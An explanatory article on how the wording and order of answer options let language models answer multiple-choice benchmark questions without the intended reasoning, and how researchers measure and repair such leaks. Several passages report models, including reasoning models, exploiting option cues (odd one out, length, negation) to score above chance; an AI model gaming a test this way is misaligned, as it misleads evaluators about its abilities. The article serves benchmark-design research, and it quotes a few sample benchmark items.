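# Wrong answer options as shortcuts in multiple-choice benchmarks, and what shuffling and deleting options does about them

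## How multiple-choice questions can be answered without reasoning

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure what an AI system knows or can work out. Many benchmarks for large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consist of multiple-choice questions. Each question, or item, has a stem (the question text) and a list of options, one of which is correct. The others are distractors, wrong answers meant to attract a test-taker who lacks the knowledge. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) includes an item whose stem asks what heat, light and sound are all forms of. The correct answer is "energy", and the distractors are "fuel", "matter" and "electricity".

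A model should arrive at "energy" by understanding the stem, recalling some physics and checking the options against it. On some items, though, a model can choose correctly from the options alone, and its score then counts as evidence of an ability it may not have used. Benchmark designers have tried to fix this by shuffling the options, deleting some of them, or deleting whole questions. Which of these fixes can work depends on where the clue is.

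### Why benchmarks use the format

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber trace the multiple-choice format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914. The US Army tried it at scale in 1917, and automatic scoring machines later brought it into schools and college admissions. Educators value it because, according to *Multiple-Choice Item Distractor Development Using Topic Modeling Approaches*, the questions are quick to administer, are easy to score objectively and can sample a wide range of content.

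Benchmark designers use multiple-choice questions because a program can grade them by comparing one letter with the answer key, whereas a person or another model has to judge whether a free-form answer matches the reference answer in meaning. Researchers at first had models score each option separately. In 2023, Robinson and Wingate showed that researchers could instead put the question and all the options into a single prompt and ask for a letter, which also lets the model compare the options. This soon became standard. By 2025, according to Balepur and colleagues, multiple-choice tasks made up 32% of the tasks in HELM, a widely used evaluation suite, and 71% of those in OpenAI's model card for GPT-4.

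Guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions. A random guess among k options is right 1/k of the time, so the chance level is 50% for two options, 25% for four, and 10% for ten. Many studies use a slightly stricter baseline, the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most frequent answer in the key. If a model is given only the options and clearly beats both baselines, the options must carry information about which one is correct.

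### An item whose options give the answer away

Suppose a model is given four answer options without the question: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and soda can. The correct answer is the soda can. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for flagging flaws in multiple-choice items, uses this example to show two ways a model can reach that answer. The model can pick the odd one out, since only the soda can is a drink. Or it can infer from the other three options, which do not degrade, that the missing question is probably about recycling, and then answer that question.

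The odd-one-out guess and the inference about recycling produce the same letter, so accuracy alone cannot separate them. The guess requires nothing that a question about recycling should test. The inference draws on relevant knowledge, and BenchMarker treats it as less of a problem.

A shortcut in a multiple-choice question is a cue that yields the correct answer without the ability the question should test. The wider idea of shortcut learning comes from research on neural networks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes it as learning a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Its toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least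 three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned the location rule. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes. A test with the original layout could not have exposed the problem, because all three rules pass it.

Geirhos and colleagues draw a parallel with exams. On a history question about whether Hannibal's army had 19, 34 or 40 elephants, a student who memorized the chapter the night before does better than one who spent weeks trying to understand the period. Educational researchers call such memorization surface learning and have found that it helps on typical multiple-choice exams.

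### Learned cues, cues found on the spot, and memorised questions

Discussions of shortcuts often run together three different ways in which a model can get an item right without the intended reasoning.

A model can learn a cue by training on similar questions. In *Being Negative but Constructively*, Chao, Hu and Sha (2017) trained a small neural network on only the answer options from Visual7W, a dataset of four-option questions about photographs. Without the photographs or the question text, the network answered 52.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 25% by chance. The same network with the photographs and question text included reached only 65.7%.

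Much of the explanation turned out to be simple counting. The 69,817 training questions had 19,503 distinct correct answers, each of which was correct about 3.6 times on average. Had the distractors come evenly from the same pool, each of these answers would also have appeared about 10.7 times as a distractor. It appeared 7.2 times, because the annotators who wrote the distractors tended to write things that were seldom correct anywhere. Chao and colleagues turned this imbalance into a rule. If an option occurs T times as a correct answer and D times as a distractor in the training data, and each question has three distractors, then

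P(correct) = T / (T + D/3),

with 0.5 for an option that never occurs there. An option with the average counts gets 3.6 / (3.6 + 2.4) = 0.60, where even use would have given 0.50. Choosing the option with the highest value scored 48.7% on the test questions. Nobody could spot this cue by reading a single item, since it exists only in the statistics of the whole dataset, and a model that had never trained on Visual7W would not have the counts.

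The soda can cue is different because a model can find it on the spot by comparing the four options. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, sometimes make this comparison explicitly. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. The model wrote that most of these belong in a kitchen and chose the car engine. This was correct, because the question, which the model had not been shown, asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat. The researchers then replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer but belongs in a kitchen. This time the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong.

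This is one example, and a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. The researchers treat such reasoning as soft evidence. Here the edit supports it, because the model stopped answering correctly when the cue mentioned in its reasoning was removed.

Finally, a benchmark question or its options may have been in the model's training data, which is called contamination. Developers rarely publish that data, so the BenchMarker team searches the web instead, assuming that whatever is online has probably been used for training. Their tool found 47% of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, on web pages.

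However, contamination does not show that a model has memorised anything. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested for memorisation directly by giving four language models the stem with four copies of the correct answer, four blanks or no options, and asking for the letter of the correct option. A model could do well only if it had memorised the letter. Across three benchmarks, the models beat the majority baseline only once with these prompts, and barely. When given the real options without the stem, they beat it in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

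This is good evidence that those particular models did not succeed by recalling stored letters. It is weaker evidence against memorisation in general, because a model that had stored the words of the correct answer, and not its letter, would fail this test but could still recognise those words among the real options. The models also date from 2023 or early 2024, so the result does not rule out that later ones rely on stored letters.

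### Cues in the order and cues in the text

The most useful distinction for repairing a benchmark is between cues in the order of the options and cues in their text.

An order cue comes from the position of the correct option. If 40% of the correct answers in a four-option benchmark were at C, a model that always answered C would score 40% without reading anything. Language models do tend to prefer options for their position or letter, regardless of content, which is called position bias. This bias raises a model's score only when the positions it prefers happen to contain more than their share of correct answers. If the correct answers were spread evenly, a model that always answered C would score 25%.

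A text cue is in the wording of the options, so shuffling them does not remove it. The soda can is the only drink in the list whether it is option A or option D. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, found such cues in the Story Cloze task, where a model must choose the right ending for a four-sentence story from two candidates. Right endings were slightly longer and used more pronouns, while wrong ones used more negative words such as "hates". These differences are unlikely to reflect personal style, because the same person wrote both endings. Without the story, a simple classifier that scored each ending by its length, word sequences and character sequences picked the right one 72.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It scored each ending separately, so the order of the two could not have helped it.

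Some text cues appear within a single option, while others appear only when the options are compared, such as one even number among three odd ones. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger had models judge each option separately, without seeing the question. On two science and general-knowledge benchmarks, the models were less accurate this way than when they saw all the options together, so cues within single options did not explain all of their success.

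Shuffling the options removes cues in their order but not in their text. In the toy example, moving the stars and moons to random places defeats the rule based on location but not the one based on white pixels. Similarly, shuffling makes a memorised answer letter useless, but a model that has memorised the answer's text can still use it. Deleting an option can disrupt a comparison between options, but it doesn't change the wording of the correct answer. It also raises the chance level, from 25% to 33% when four options become three.

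### Earlier work on students and on models

Educational researchers had studied this problem in people for decades. They use the term test-wiseness for a student's skill at exploiting a test's format, a concept that *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness* traces to Thorndike in 1951. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* notes that item writers attend more to the correct answer than to the distractors, so grammatical slips tend to collect in the distractors and a test-wise student can rule those out. Katz, Lautenschlager and their co-workers reported in 1990 and 1991 that test-takers could answer many reading questions on the SAT, the US college admissions test, without the passages. Scores with and without the passages correlated strongly, and the researchers concluded that much of the performance had little to do with comprehension.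 Freedle and Kostin disputed this in 1994, and *The SAT Reading Task in Question* is the reply. Powers and Wilson (1993) examined the revised test in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*. According to Education Week (1994), they gave its questions without passages to 350 high school juniors, who beat chance but did worse than 10,000 students who had taken the full test in a trial. The students tested without passages still had the question stems, so their success cannot be attributed to the options alone.

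Machine-learning researchers ran the same kind of experiment on their own benchmarks, mostly between 2016 and 2020, and called it a partial-input test. For visual question answering, *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) paired each question with two similar images that called for different answers, and every model tested did significantly worse than on the original data. In natural language inference, a model must decide whether a premise entails a second sentence, contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) removed the premise, and a basic text classifier still got 67.0% on the largest dataset of the time, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. Crowd workers had often written contradictions by adding words like "nobody" and "no". *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language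 Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) also removed the premise and beat the majority baseline on six of ten datasets. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) scrambled the passages of a children's-book test with ten candidate answers per question, and one model still got 50.6% on names, compared with 74.9% with the real passages and 10% by chance. Inference tasks are not strictly multiple-choice, since every item has the same fixed labels and no distractors, but Richardson and Sabharwal (2020) reported above-chance accuracy on multiple-choice questions from the options alone. The models in these experiments had first trained on many examples from the same dataset, so the results mostly concern learned cues. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) showed that a language model could beat the majority baseline after seeing between 5 and 25 examples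 in its prompt, and newer models do so with none.

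## Measuring how much the options give away

A choices-only test measures how much a benchmark's options reveal about the correct answer. A researcher shows a model only the options for each question, asks it to pick the correct one, and compares its accuracy with chance. The score depends heavily on how the test is set up. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions with ten options each, the same small model scored 23% in one version and 41% in another.

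### Running the test

To measure how much the options give away, the researcher has to remove the stem and any passage, image or video that goes with it. Removing only the passage from a reading test is not enough, because a model can still combine the stem with general knowledge. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) discusses systems that do reasonably well this way. Their success shows that the questions do not require the passage, but the clue could be in the stem rather than the options.

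In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) told each model that it would see four answers to a hidden legal question and asked for the letter of the most likely one. The questions came from an official exam for Ukrainian judges, and Ovcharov had already removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, could usually answer from the options alone. Across five wordings of the prompt, tested on 400 of the remaining questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 46.3% to 52.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.0% to 34.3%, and Amazon's Nova Pro scored 22.0% to 26.5%. The wording moved the scores by a few points but never changed the order of the models, and Nova Pro always stayed within the margin of error of 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

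Wording matters more when it affects how often a model refuses. A model may reply that the question is missing, and the researcher must decide how to score that. Suppose a model refuses 200 of 1,000 four-option questions and gets 320 of the other 800 right. Its accuracy is 32% if refusals count as wrong, 40% if they are left out, and 37% if each earns a quarter of a point, the average for a random guess. Leaving refusals out can inflate the score, since a model may refuse mainly where the options offer no clue. If refusals count as wrong, the score misses any of those questions the model would have gotten right had it been made to choose an option.

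In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues gave each invalid answer a quarter of a point. Few answers were invalid, and marking them wrong instead led to the same conclusions. In their later study of reasoning models, they tried to prevent refusals by telling the models to use "any strategy necessary". With a standard prompt from a public evaluation library instead, the choices-only accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 48.4% to 41.3%. A preliminary look suggested that such drops came mostly from models declining to answer.

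Some answers are missing for reasons other than refusal. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, gave no readable letter on 18.0% of Ovcharov's choices-only questions when its replies were limited to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), because it reached the limit while still reasoning. Doubling the limit reduced the figure to 1.5%. Pixtral Large returned no letter on 71 calls, 67 of them because of errors from an overloaded server. Researchers should therefore report how many answers are missing and why, along with the score.

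The order of the options can also create the appearance of a small leak. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on 7,886 of the judges' questions, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct in 29% of the questions. Ovcharov calculated that answering A this often would by itself have earned 28.7%.

A cleaner method is to run each question once with the correct answer in each of the four positions. Suppose a model ignores the content of the options and picks position j with probability q<sub>j</sub>. Its accuracy when the correct answer is in position j is then also q<sub>j</sub>. The four probabilities add up to 1, so the four accuracies average 25%, however lopsided the model's preferences are. Anything above that comes from the text of the options. Sonnet 4.6 had a strong position bias, scoring 12.2% when the correct answer was at A and 65.0% when it was at D, but its four accuracies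 averaged 35.7%, well above chance. GPT-5.6 had almost no position bias and averaged 50.2%.

The number of questions determines how small a leak the test can detect. For an accuracy p on n questions, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Near 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval extends about 5 percentage points either way for 400 questions, 3 for 1,000 and 1 for 8,000. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has only 198, so a choices-only score of 30% there would be consistent with guessing. If each question is run in four option orders, the interval should still treat it as one unit, because the four answers are correlated.

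Including a benchmark on which models should score no better than chance also helps to check the test itself. Ovcharov used LEXam, a collection of Swiss law exams. Its four-option questions have answers such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the stem, so a model that sees only the options has nothing to recognise. Without the stem, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on the 1,655 questions, slightly below chance, so the above-chance results on the judges' exam are unlikely to come from a flaw in the procedure.

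### Comparing benchmarks with different numbers of options

An accuracy of 40% is modest on a four-option benchmark and striking on a ten-option one. To compare the two, suppose that the options reveal the answer to the model on a share s of the questions, and that it guesses evenly among the k options on the rest. Its accuracy A is then

A = s + (1 − s)/k.

Multiplying both sides by k gives kA = ks + 1 − s, and solving for s gives

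s = (kA − 1)/(k − 1).

This is the normalised shortcut score, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect accuracy. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, used it to compare MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark with four options, with its ten-option successor MMLU-Pro. For three results of the size that choices-only tests produce, it works out as follows:

- 40% with four options: (4 × 0.40 − 1)/3 = 0.20
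- 23% with ten options: (10 × 0.23 − 1)/9 ≈ 0.14
- 51% with ten options: (10 × 0.51 − 1)/9 ≈ 0.46

Some benchmarks mix questions with different numbers of options. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand works of art, scores each question separately and then averages the scores. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1/(k − 1), which is −1 with two options and about −0.11 with ten. Using the average number of options instead can show a leak where there is none. If half the questions have two options and half have ten, a model that guesses gets 50% of the first half right and 10% of the second, or 30% overall. Putting 30% and the average of six options into the formula gives 0.16, while scoring each question separately gives 0.

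The score should not be read as the literal share of questions that the options answer, because its derivation assumes that a model either finds the answer or guesses blindly. A real model may rule out some options and guess among the rest. If it always ruled out two wrong options out of four, it would score 50%, or 0.33 on the normalised scale, without ever identifying an answer. The formula also ignores position bias and converts Llama 3.1 8B's 29.2% to 0.06, so the researcher has to deal with option order first.

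### Prompting a model with the options alone

The weakest version of the test asks an ordinary language model for a letter, with no reasoning beforehand. *Artifacts or Abduction* used this version to test four models on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most likely continuation of a short text. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases. The largest gap was 33 percentage points, for Meta's LLaMA-2 70B, which scored 58.5% on HellaSwag. HellaSwag was the only one of the three benchmarks for which people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the distractors, which may have left a difference in style. Balepur and colleagues also compared three sizes of LLaMA-2 and found that choices-only accuracy rose with size.

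A stronger version of the test lets the model reason about the options before it answers. Raman and colleagues ran it on 27 models and 15 benchmarks, with up to 5,000 questions from most of them. The worst reasoning model scored higher than the best non-reasoning model. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, scored 13 percentage points above chance across the benchmarks, which would be a normalised score of 0.17 if every question had four options. ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA (a test of everyday physical knowledge) were the most exposed. All but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA, where chance is 50% because each question has two options.

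A few non-reasoning models scored below chance. Raman and colleagues attribute this to signals in the options that pointed away from the correct answer, mostly in benchmarks that began as free-answer tests and had options added later. A score well below chance is also a sign that the options leak information, since a model that learned to avoid the tempting ones would do better than guessing.

The non-reasoning models in this test also wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the test compared models trained to reason with models only told to. The two groups also differ in other ways, including age and general ability, so the test doesn't show that reasoning itself is what lets models exploit the options.

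Comparing the same model with and without reasoning shows a weaker effect. In their study of reasoning models, Balepur and colleagues made this comparison for 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Reasoning raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs, compared with 25 when the models could also see the stem. Giving GPT-5 Mini more room to reason barely helped. Ovcharov found a similar pattern when asking Sonnet 4.6 to think step by step. This clearly raised its accuracy with the question, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Without the question, accuracy rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, which could be noise.

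These results are consistent with general ability mattering more than reasoning itself. On the judges' exam, DeepSeek R1 reasoned at length about the options and scored about 26%, while GPT-5.6, which also reasons, scored 51.5% on the same questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. A researcher who wants to know how much a benchmark's options give away should therefore test the strongest models available with reasoning turned on, since reasoning sometimes raises scores and rarely lowers them.

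The same test works for reading comprehension if both the passage and the question are removed. *No Question, No Passage, No Problem* reports that commercial language models, given only the answer options and no examples, beat the majority baseline on all five reading benchmarks tested. This test is stricter than older ones that kept the question, because the options are the only part of the item that could have helped. The models did about as well when told to eliminate distractors one by one, or to imagine a passage that would justify one of the options. The researchers take this as evidence that the models normally reason in some such way. Similar accuracy is weak evidence for that, because two methods can get the same number of questions right but not the same ones. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, plain choices-only prompting and a method that first guessed the missing question had similar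 accuracies on two of the three benchmarks. However, the questions they answered correctly overlapped only moderately, averaging 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Training a classifier on the options

The strongest version of the test trains a model to predict the correct answer from the options alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Where a benchmark came with training questions, they used those. Otherwise, they split the test questions at random, trained on one half and measured accuracy on the other. The table gives their results, with normalised scores calculated from the rounded accuracies.

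| Benchmark | Options | Test | Accuracy | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | Prompted | 23% | 0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | Trained | 41% | 0.34 |
| MMLU | 4 | Trained | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | Trained | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | Trained | 51% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | Trained | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | Trained | 87% | 0.83 |

SuperGPQA is a graduate-level benchmark whose makers used language models to help write the questions. On MMMU-Pro, which asks questions about images, the classifier reached 51% without seeing the image or the question. It also scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag meant to have fewer flaws.

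The first two rows use the same underlying model on the same benchmark, and training raised the normalised score from 0.14 to 0.34. Two MMLU-Pro questions help explain why. In one, about which components of eukaryotic cells bacteria lack, the correct option lists six components and is much longer than the others. In the other, about a change in entropy, the correct answer is "0", the only option without a unit. A prompted model might detect that one option is unusually long, but it would have to guess whether long options in this benchmark tend to be correct. The classifier can learn this from many answered examples. It can also combine cues that are too faint to be useful individually, like the answer counts in Visual7W.

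The classifier's raw accuracies on MMLU and MMLU-Pro are almost the same, 39% and 41%, but on the normalised scale MMLU-Pro's options give away nearly twice as much. Raman and colleagues found the opposite for most of the models they prompted, which exploited MMLU more than MMLU-Pro. The classifier probably gets a higher normalised score on MMLU-Pro because the extra distractors, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, are individually plausible but share stylistic patterns that become visible over thousands of questions. Chandak and colleagues also blame the generated distractors. The comparison does not prove this, because MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in its selection of questions as well as its number of options.

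Training a model on the answer options can reveal either more or less than prompting one. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues trained T5-Large, a smaller, older language model, on the options from HellaSwag and ARC. On HellaSwag it scored 72.1%, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA-2 70B when prompted. On ARC it stayed close to the majority baseline, which the prompted models beat, so a test that relied only on training T5 would have missed the leak. The researchers concluded that the large models used knowledge from their original training, such as which statements about science are true, and that T5 could not learn this from ARC's options. Too few training questions might also explain the result.

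A poor classifier can also understate how much a benchmark's options give away. When Chandak and colleagues replaced Qwen3-4B with DeBERTa, a language model with about 500 million parameters, it reached similar accuracy on MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA v2. But on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which have ten options per question, its errors on the training questions did not fall. Before concluding from a near-chance score that the options give little away, a researcher should check that the classifier was able to fit its training data.

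### Why the scores are lower bounds

Chandak and colleagues describe their accuracies as lower bounds, because no single classifier is guaranteed to find every regularity in the options. The two-option case shows this most simply. If the researcher puts the correct answer first half the time, the best accuracy that any method could reach is

(1 + D)/2,

where D is the total variation distance between two distributions of option pairs, those with the correct answer first and those with it second. This distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical, so that the options reveal nothing, and 1 when they never overlap. The classifier's 83% on TruthfulQA v2 implies that D is at least 0.66, apart from sampling error. With two options, this bound is the same number as the normalised score. A better classifier could only raise it.

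Prompted scores are lower bounds for the same reason, and usually looser ones. A better prompt could raise them, as Balepur and colleagues say of their own results, and so could a better model. On the judges' questions, GPT-5.4 scored 34.9% and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, so testing only GPT-5.4 would have underestimated the leak by a wide margin.

However, a model that can answer a question from its options alone might still answer it properly when it also sees the stem, so a choices-only score is not a lower bound on how often the model relies on the options when it has both. *Artifacts or Abduction* therefore treats choices-only accuracy as an initial upper bound on the use of shortcuts, while Chandak and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on how much the options reveal.

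Comparing a model's scores with and without the stem gives some indication of how much the stem contributes. Balepur and colleagues found wide gaps between the two scores on ARC and MMLU, so the models there must have been using more than the options. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Cohere's Command R scored about the same with and without the stem when they answered without reasoning. The stem may therefore have contributed little to their scores on the full questions. When they reasoned before answering, the gap widened noticeably.

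## Finding which cue gives the answer away

A choices-only score shows that the options leak information, but designers can't repair a benchmark until they know what the cue is. They can check whether some property of the options, such as length, predicts the correct answer. They can also change that property and see whether models change their answers. The two checks can give different results, because models may ignore a cue that is in the benchmark or respond strongly to one that the benchmark doesn't contain.

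### The odd one out in TruthfulQA

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA paired each correct answer with several wrong ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. Random guessing would score 22.4% on the 256 questions Turner examined. Turner did this work with Mark Kurzeja as part of a Google DeepMind project.

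The tree combines two rules. The first eliminates any option that implies another, because if it were correct, the other would be too, and each question has only one correct answer. For example, the question of whether water can be turned into wine has four options: a "no", a plain "yes", a "yes" that credits Jesus, and a "yes" that credits miracles. The last two imply the plain "yes", so the rule eliminates both. The second rule picks the option least like the rest, which here is the "no". The tree applies each rule separately, keeps the smaller set of surviving options, and picks one of them at random. For the wine question, the first rule leaves two options and the second leaves only the "no", so the tree picks "no", which is correct.

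The odd-one-out rule alone scored 73%, accounting for most of the tree's 79.6% accuracy. Both rules failed on only 37 of the 256 questions. The 79.6% figure relies on Turner's own hand labels of where each rule applied, and Turner later noted that a logical error had probably made it slightly too high. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules, again without the questions, the tree scored 66.6%. This is a better estimate of what an actual program could do, and still about three times the chance level.

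*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025), a reply from the benchmark's creators, explains where the cue came from. They had designed TruthfulQA mainly for free-form answers, and had written many reference answers as paraphrases of one another so that graders could recognise different wordings. The original multiple-choice test computed the model's probability for each answer separately, so the paraphrases never appeared together in a prompt. They became a clue only when other researchers began putting all the options in one prompt.

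Evans and colleagues replaced this version with one that has two options per question, so neither can be the odd one out. They picked each wrong answer by hand to express the relevant misconception, and kept it close to the correct answer in format and length where they could.

They also argued that models had probably not been exploiting the old version much, because nearly all of them scored higher on the new one. If the extra options gave away answers, capable models should have done better with them. This is weak evidence, because a guess is more likely to be right with two options than with five. Suppose a model scores 68% with five options and 75% with two. Its normalised scores are 0.60 and 0.50, so it did better on the old version relative to chance, even though its accuracy was lower.

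### Negation and hedging in the revised version

The choices-only classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained still scored 83% on the revised TruthfulQA. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that wording is part of the reason. They report that 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. True answers also tend to be a little longer and to contain more hedges (words that soften a claim).

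A simple classifier given six measurements of each answer's wording and length labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly as true or false, where chance is 50%. Without the number of negations, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. Removing the measure of hedging lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so hedging was a much weaker cue than negation.

Negation is hard to classify as a flawed cue. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so "no" is often the correct answer. But a model could learn to prefer negative answers without being able to tell which beliefs are false.

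The remaining gap between 68.9% and 83% may have causes other than wording. Chandak and colleagues' classifier could compare the two answers, while this one judged each answer separately, which is harder. Many TruthfulQA answers are also complete statements, and a language model may be able to identify a false one without seeing the question.

To check that models can learn the wording cue, Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs on similar misconceptions with the cue reversed. The false answers were longer and hedged, and they opened with a negation, while the true ones were plain positive statements. A classifier built on Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and trained on TruthfulQA chose the true answer in only 26.7% of these pairs, compared with 63.4% of 131 factual pairs written without regard to the cue. Guessing would have given a score of about 50% on the reversed pairs, so this classifier must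 have been relying on the wording. Another classifier, built on a larger text-embedding model called BGE-Multi-Gemma2, did not rely on it, scoring about 63% on the reversed pairs and 64% on the others.

### Length

Correct options are often longer than distractors because item writers add qualifications to make them strictly true. To test how strongly models respond to length, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, asked GPT-4o to lengthen the options in MMLU without hinting at the answer. They then made two versions of the benchmark, one where only the correct option was long and one where only a single wrong option was long. In the first version, a question about the capital of France listed "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine" beside "Berlin", "Madrid" and "Rome".

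| Model | Original MMLU | Correct option lengthened | One wrong option lengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 85.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4% | 94.1% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% |

Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 29 percentage points higher when the correct option was lengthened and 24 points lower when a wrong option was lengthened. GPT-4o's score changed much less, and by at most one point on the harder ARC questions, where it already scored 96.5%. The amount of extra text also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.0% when the lengthened correct option had at most ten words and 84.0% when it had at least twenty.

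Length may not be the whole explanation, because one long option among three short ones also stands out. When Zhao and colleagues lengthened all the wrong options, leaving the correct one as the only short option, models tended to choose it. This suggests that they were partly picking the option that looked different. Flaws in the rewriting are a less likely explanation, since a manual check of 100 rewritten questions found a problem in only one. The models answered without reasoning first, so reasoning models might behave differently.

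The experiment shows that models respond to length, but not that length gives away answers in the original MMLU. It clearly does in HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). In HaluEval's question-answering part, Namjoo and colleagues found that hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3. Turner and Kurzeja found that calling every answer longer than about 27 characters a hallucination was right 93.3% of the time, while GPT-3.5 scored 62.6% on the actual task. Because the shorter answer is usually right, a rule that favours long options would usually pick the wrong one. Another benchmark, HaluBench, has the same cue because it took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval.

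### Differences in who wrote the options

Length differences often appear because the correct answers and the distractors come from different sources. Perez, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *SUREON*, had this problem while building a benchmark of questions about surgical videos. The correct answers came from surgeons' narration of the videos, but a language model made up the distractors from its general knowledge, and these were shorter and vaguer.

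The team tried several kinds of replacement distractors, including correct answers from other questions of the same type and ones written by language models, with or without up to 100 real correct answers as examples of style. For each set, they tested Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B without the video, before and after fine-tuning it on questions and options from that set. The model still saw the question, so this was not a choices-only test, and some of its success may reflect surgical knowledge. With three distractors per question, chance was 25%.

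| Distractors | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7% | 81.8% |
| Correct answers to other questions | 55.6% | 69.9% |
| Written by Llama 3.1 70B | 48.1% | 88.2% |
| Written by Llama 3.1 70B, with examples | 40.8% | 90.4% |
| Written by three models, with examples | 40.1% | 78.9% |

The distractors Llama wrote with examples look like one of the best sets when the model is tested before fine-tuning, but they are the worst when it is tested afterwards. Before fine-tuning, the model had to rely on cues it could recognise immediately, such as an unusually detailed answer, and imitating real answers made those cues less obvious. But Llama also repeats vocabulary and sentence structures across thousands of distractors. Fine-tuning let the model learn these patterns and rule out the options Llama had written.

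When correct answers to other questions are used as wrong options, they come from the same source as the real answer, so a model has no second author's style to learn. But many of them probably fit the question poorly, for instance by naming a structure that isn't involved in the operation, and an untrained model can detect that.

Perez and colleagues chose the mixture of three models, which had the lowest average over the two tests. Its distractors closely matched the correct answers in word count. Accuracy was almost 18 points lower than with the original distractors before fine-tuning, but only 3 points lower after it. Matching the lengths removed the obvious cue, but the fine-tuned model could use others that were almost as useful. The benefit of mixing is also less clear than it appears from the table, because distractors from Qwen3.5 alone, written with examples, gave 78.3% after fine-tuning.

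HellaSwag, with its human-written answers and machine-written distractors, has a similar mismatch. Balepur and colleagues recommend producing all the options with the same author, source and generation settings. This is sensible but may not be enough. Chandak and colleagues tested an imitation of MMLU made with YourBench, a tool that has a language model write the questions and all the options from a document. Their choices-only classifier scored 61% on it, compared with 39% on the real MMLU. Even a single author has to state something true for the answer and invent something false for the distractors, which can leave a difference in style, as it did in the Story Cloze endings.

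### Grammar that fits only one option

Some cues depend on how an option fits the stem. Suppose a stem reads "A doctor who treats cancer is an", and the options are "cardiologist", "oncologist", "dermatologist" and "neurologist". Only "oncologist" can follow "an", so a test-taker needs no medical knowledge to choose it. A stem with a plural verb can also rule out every singular option.

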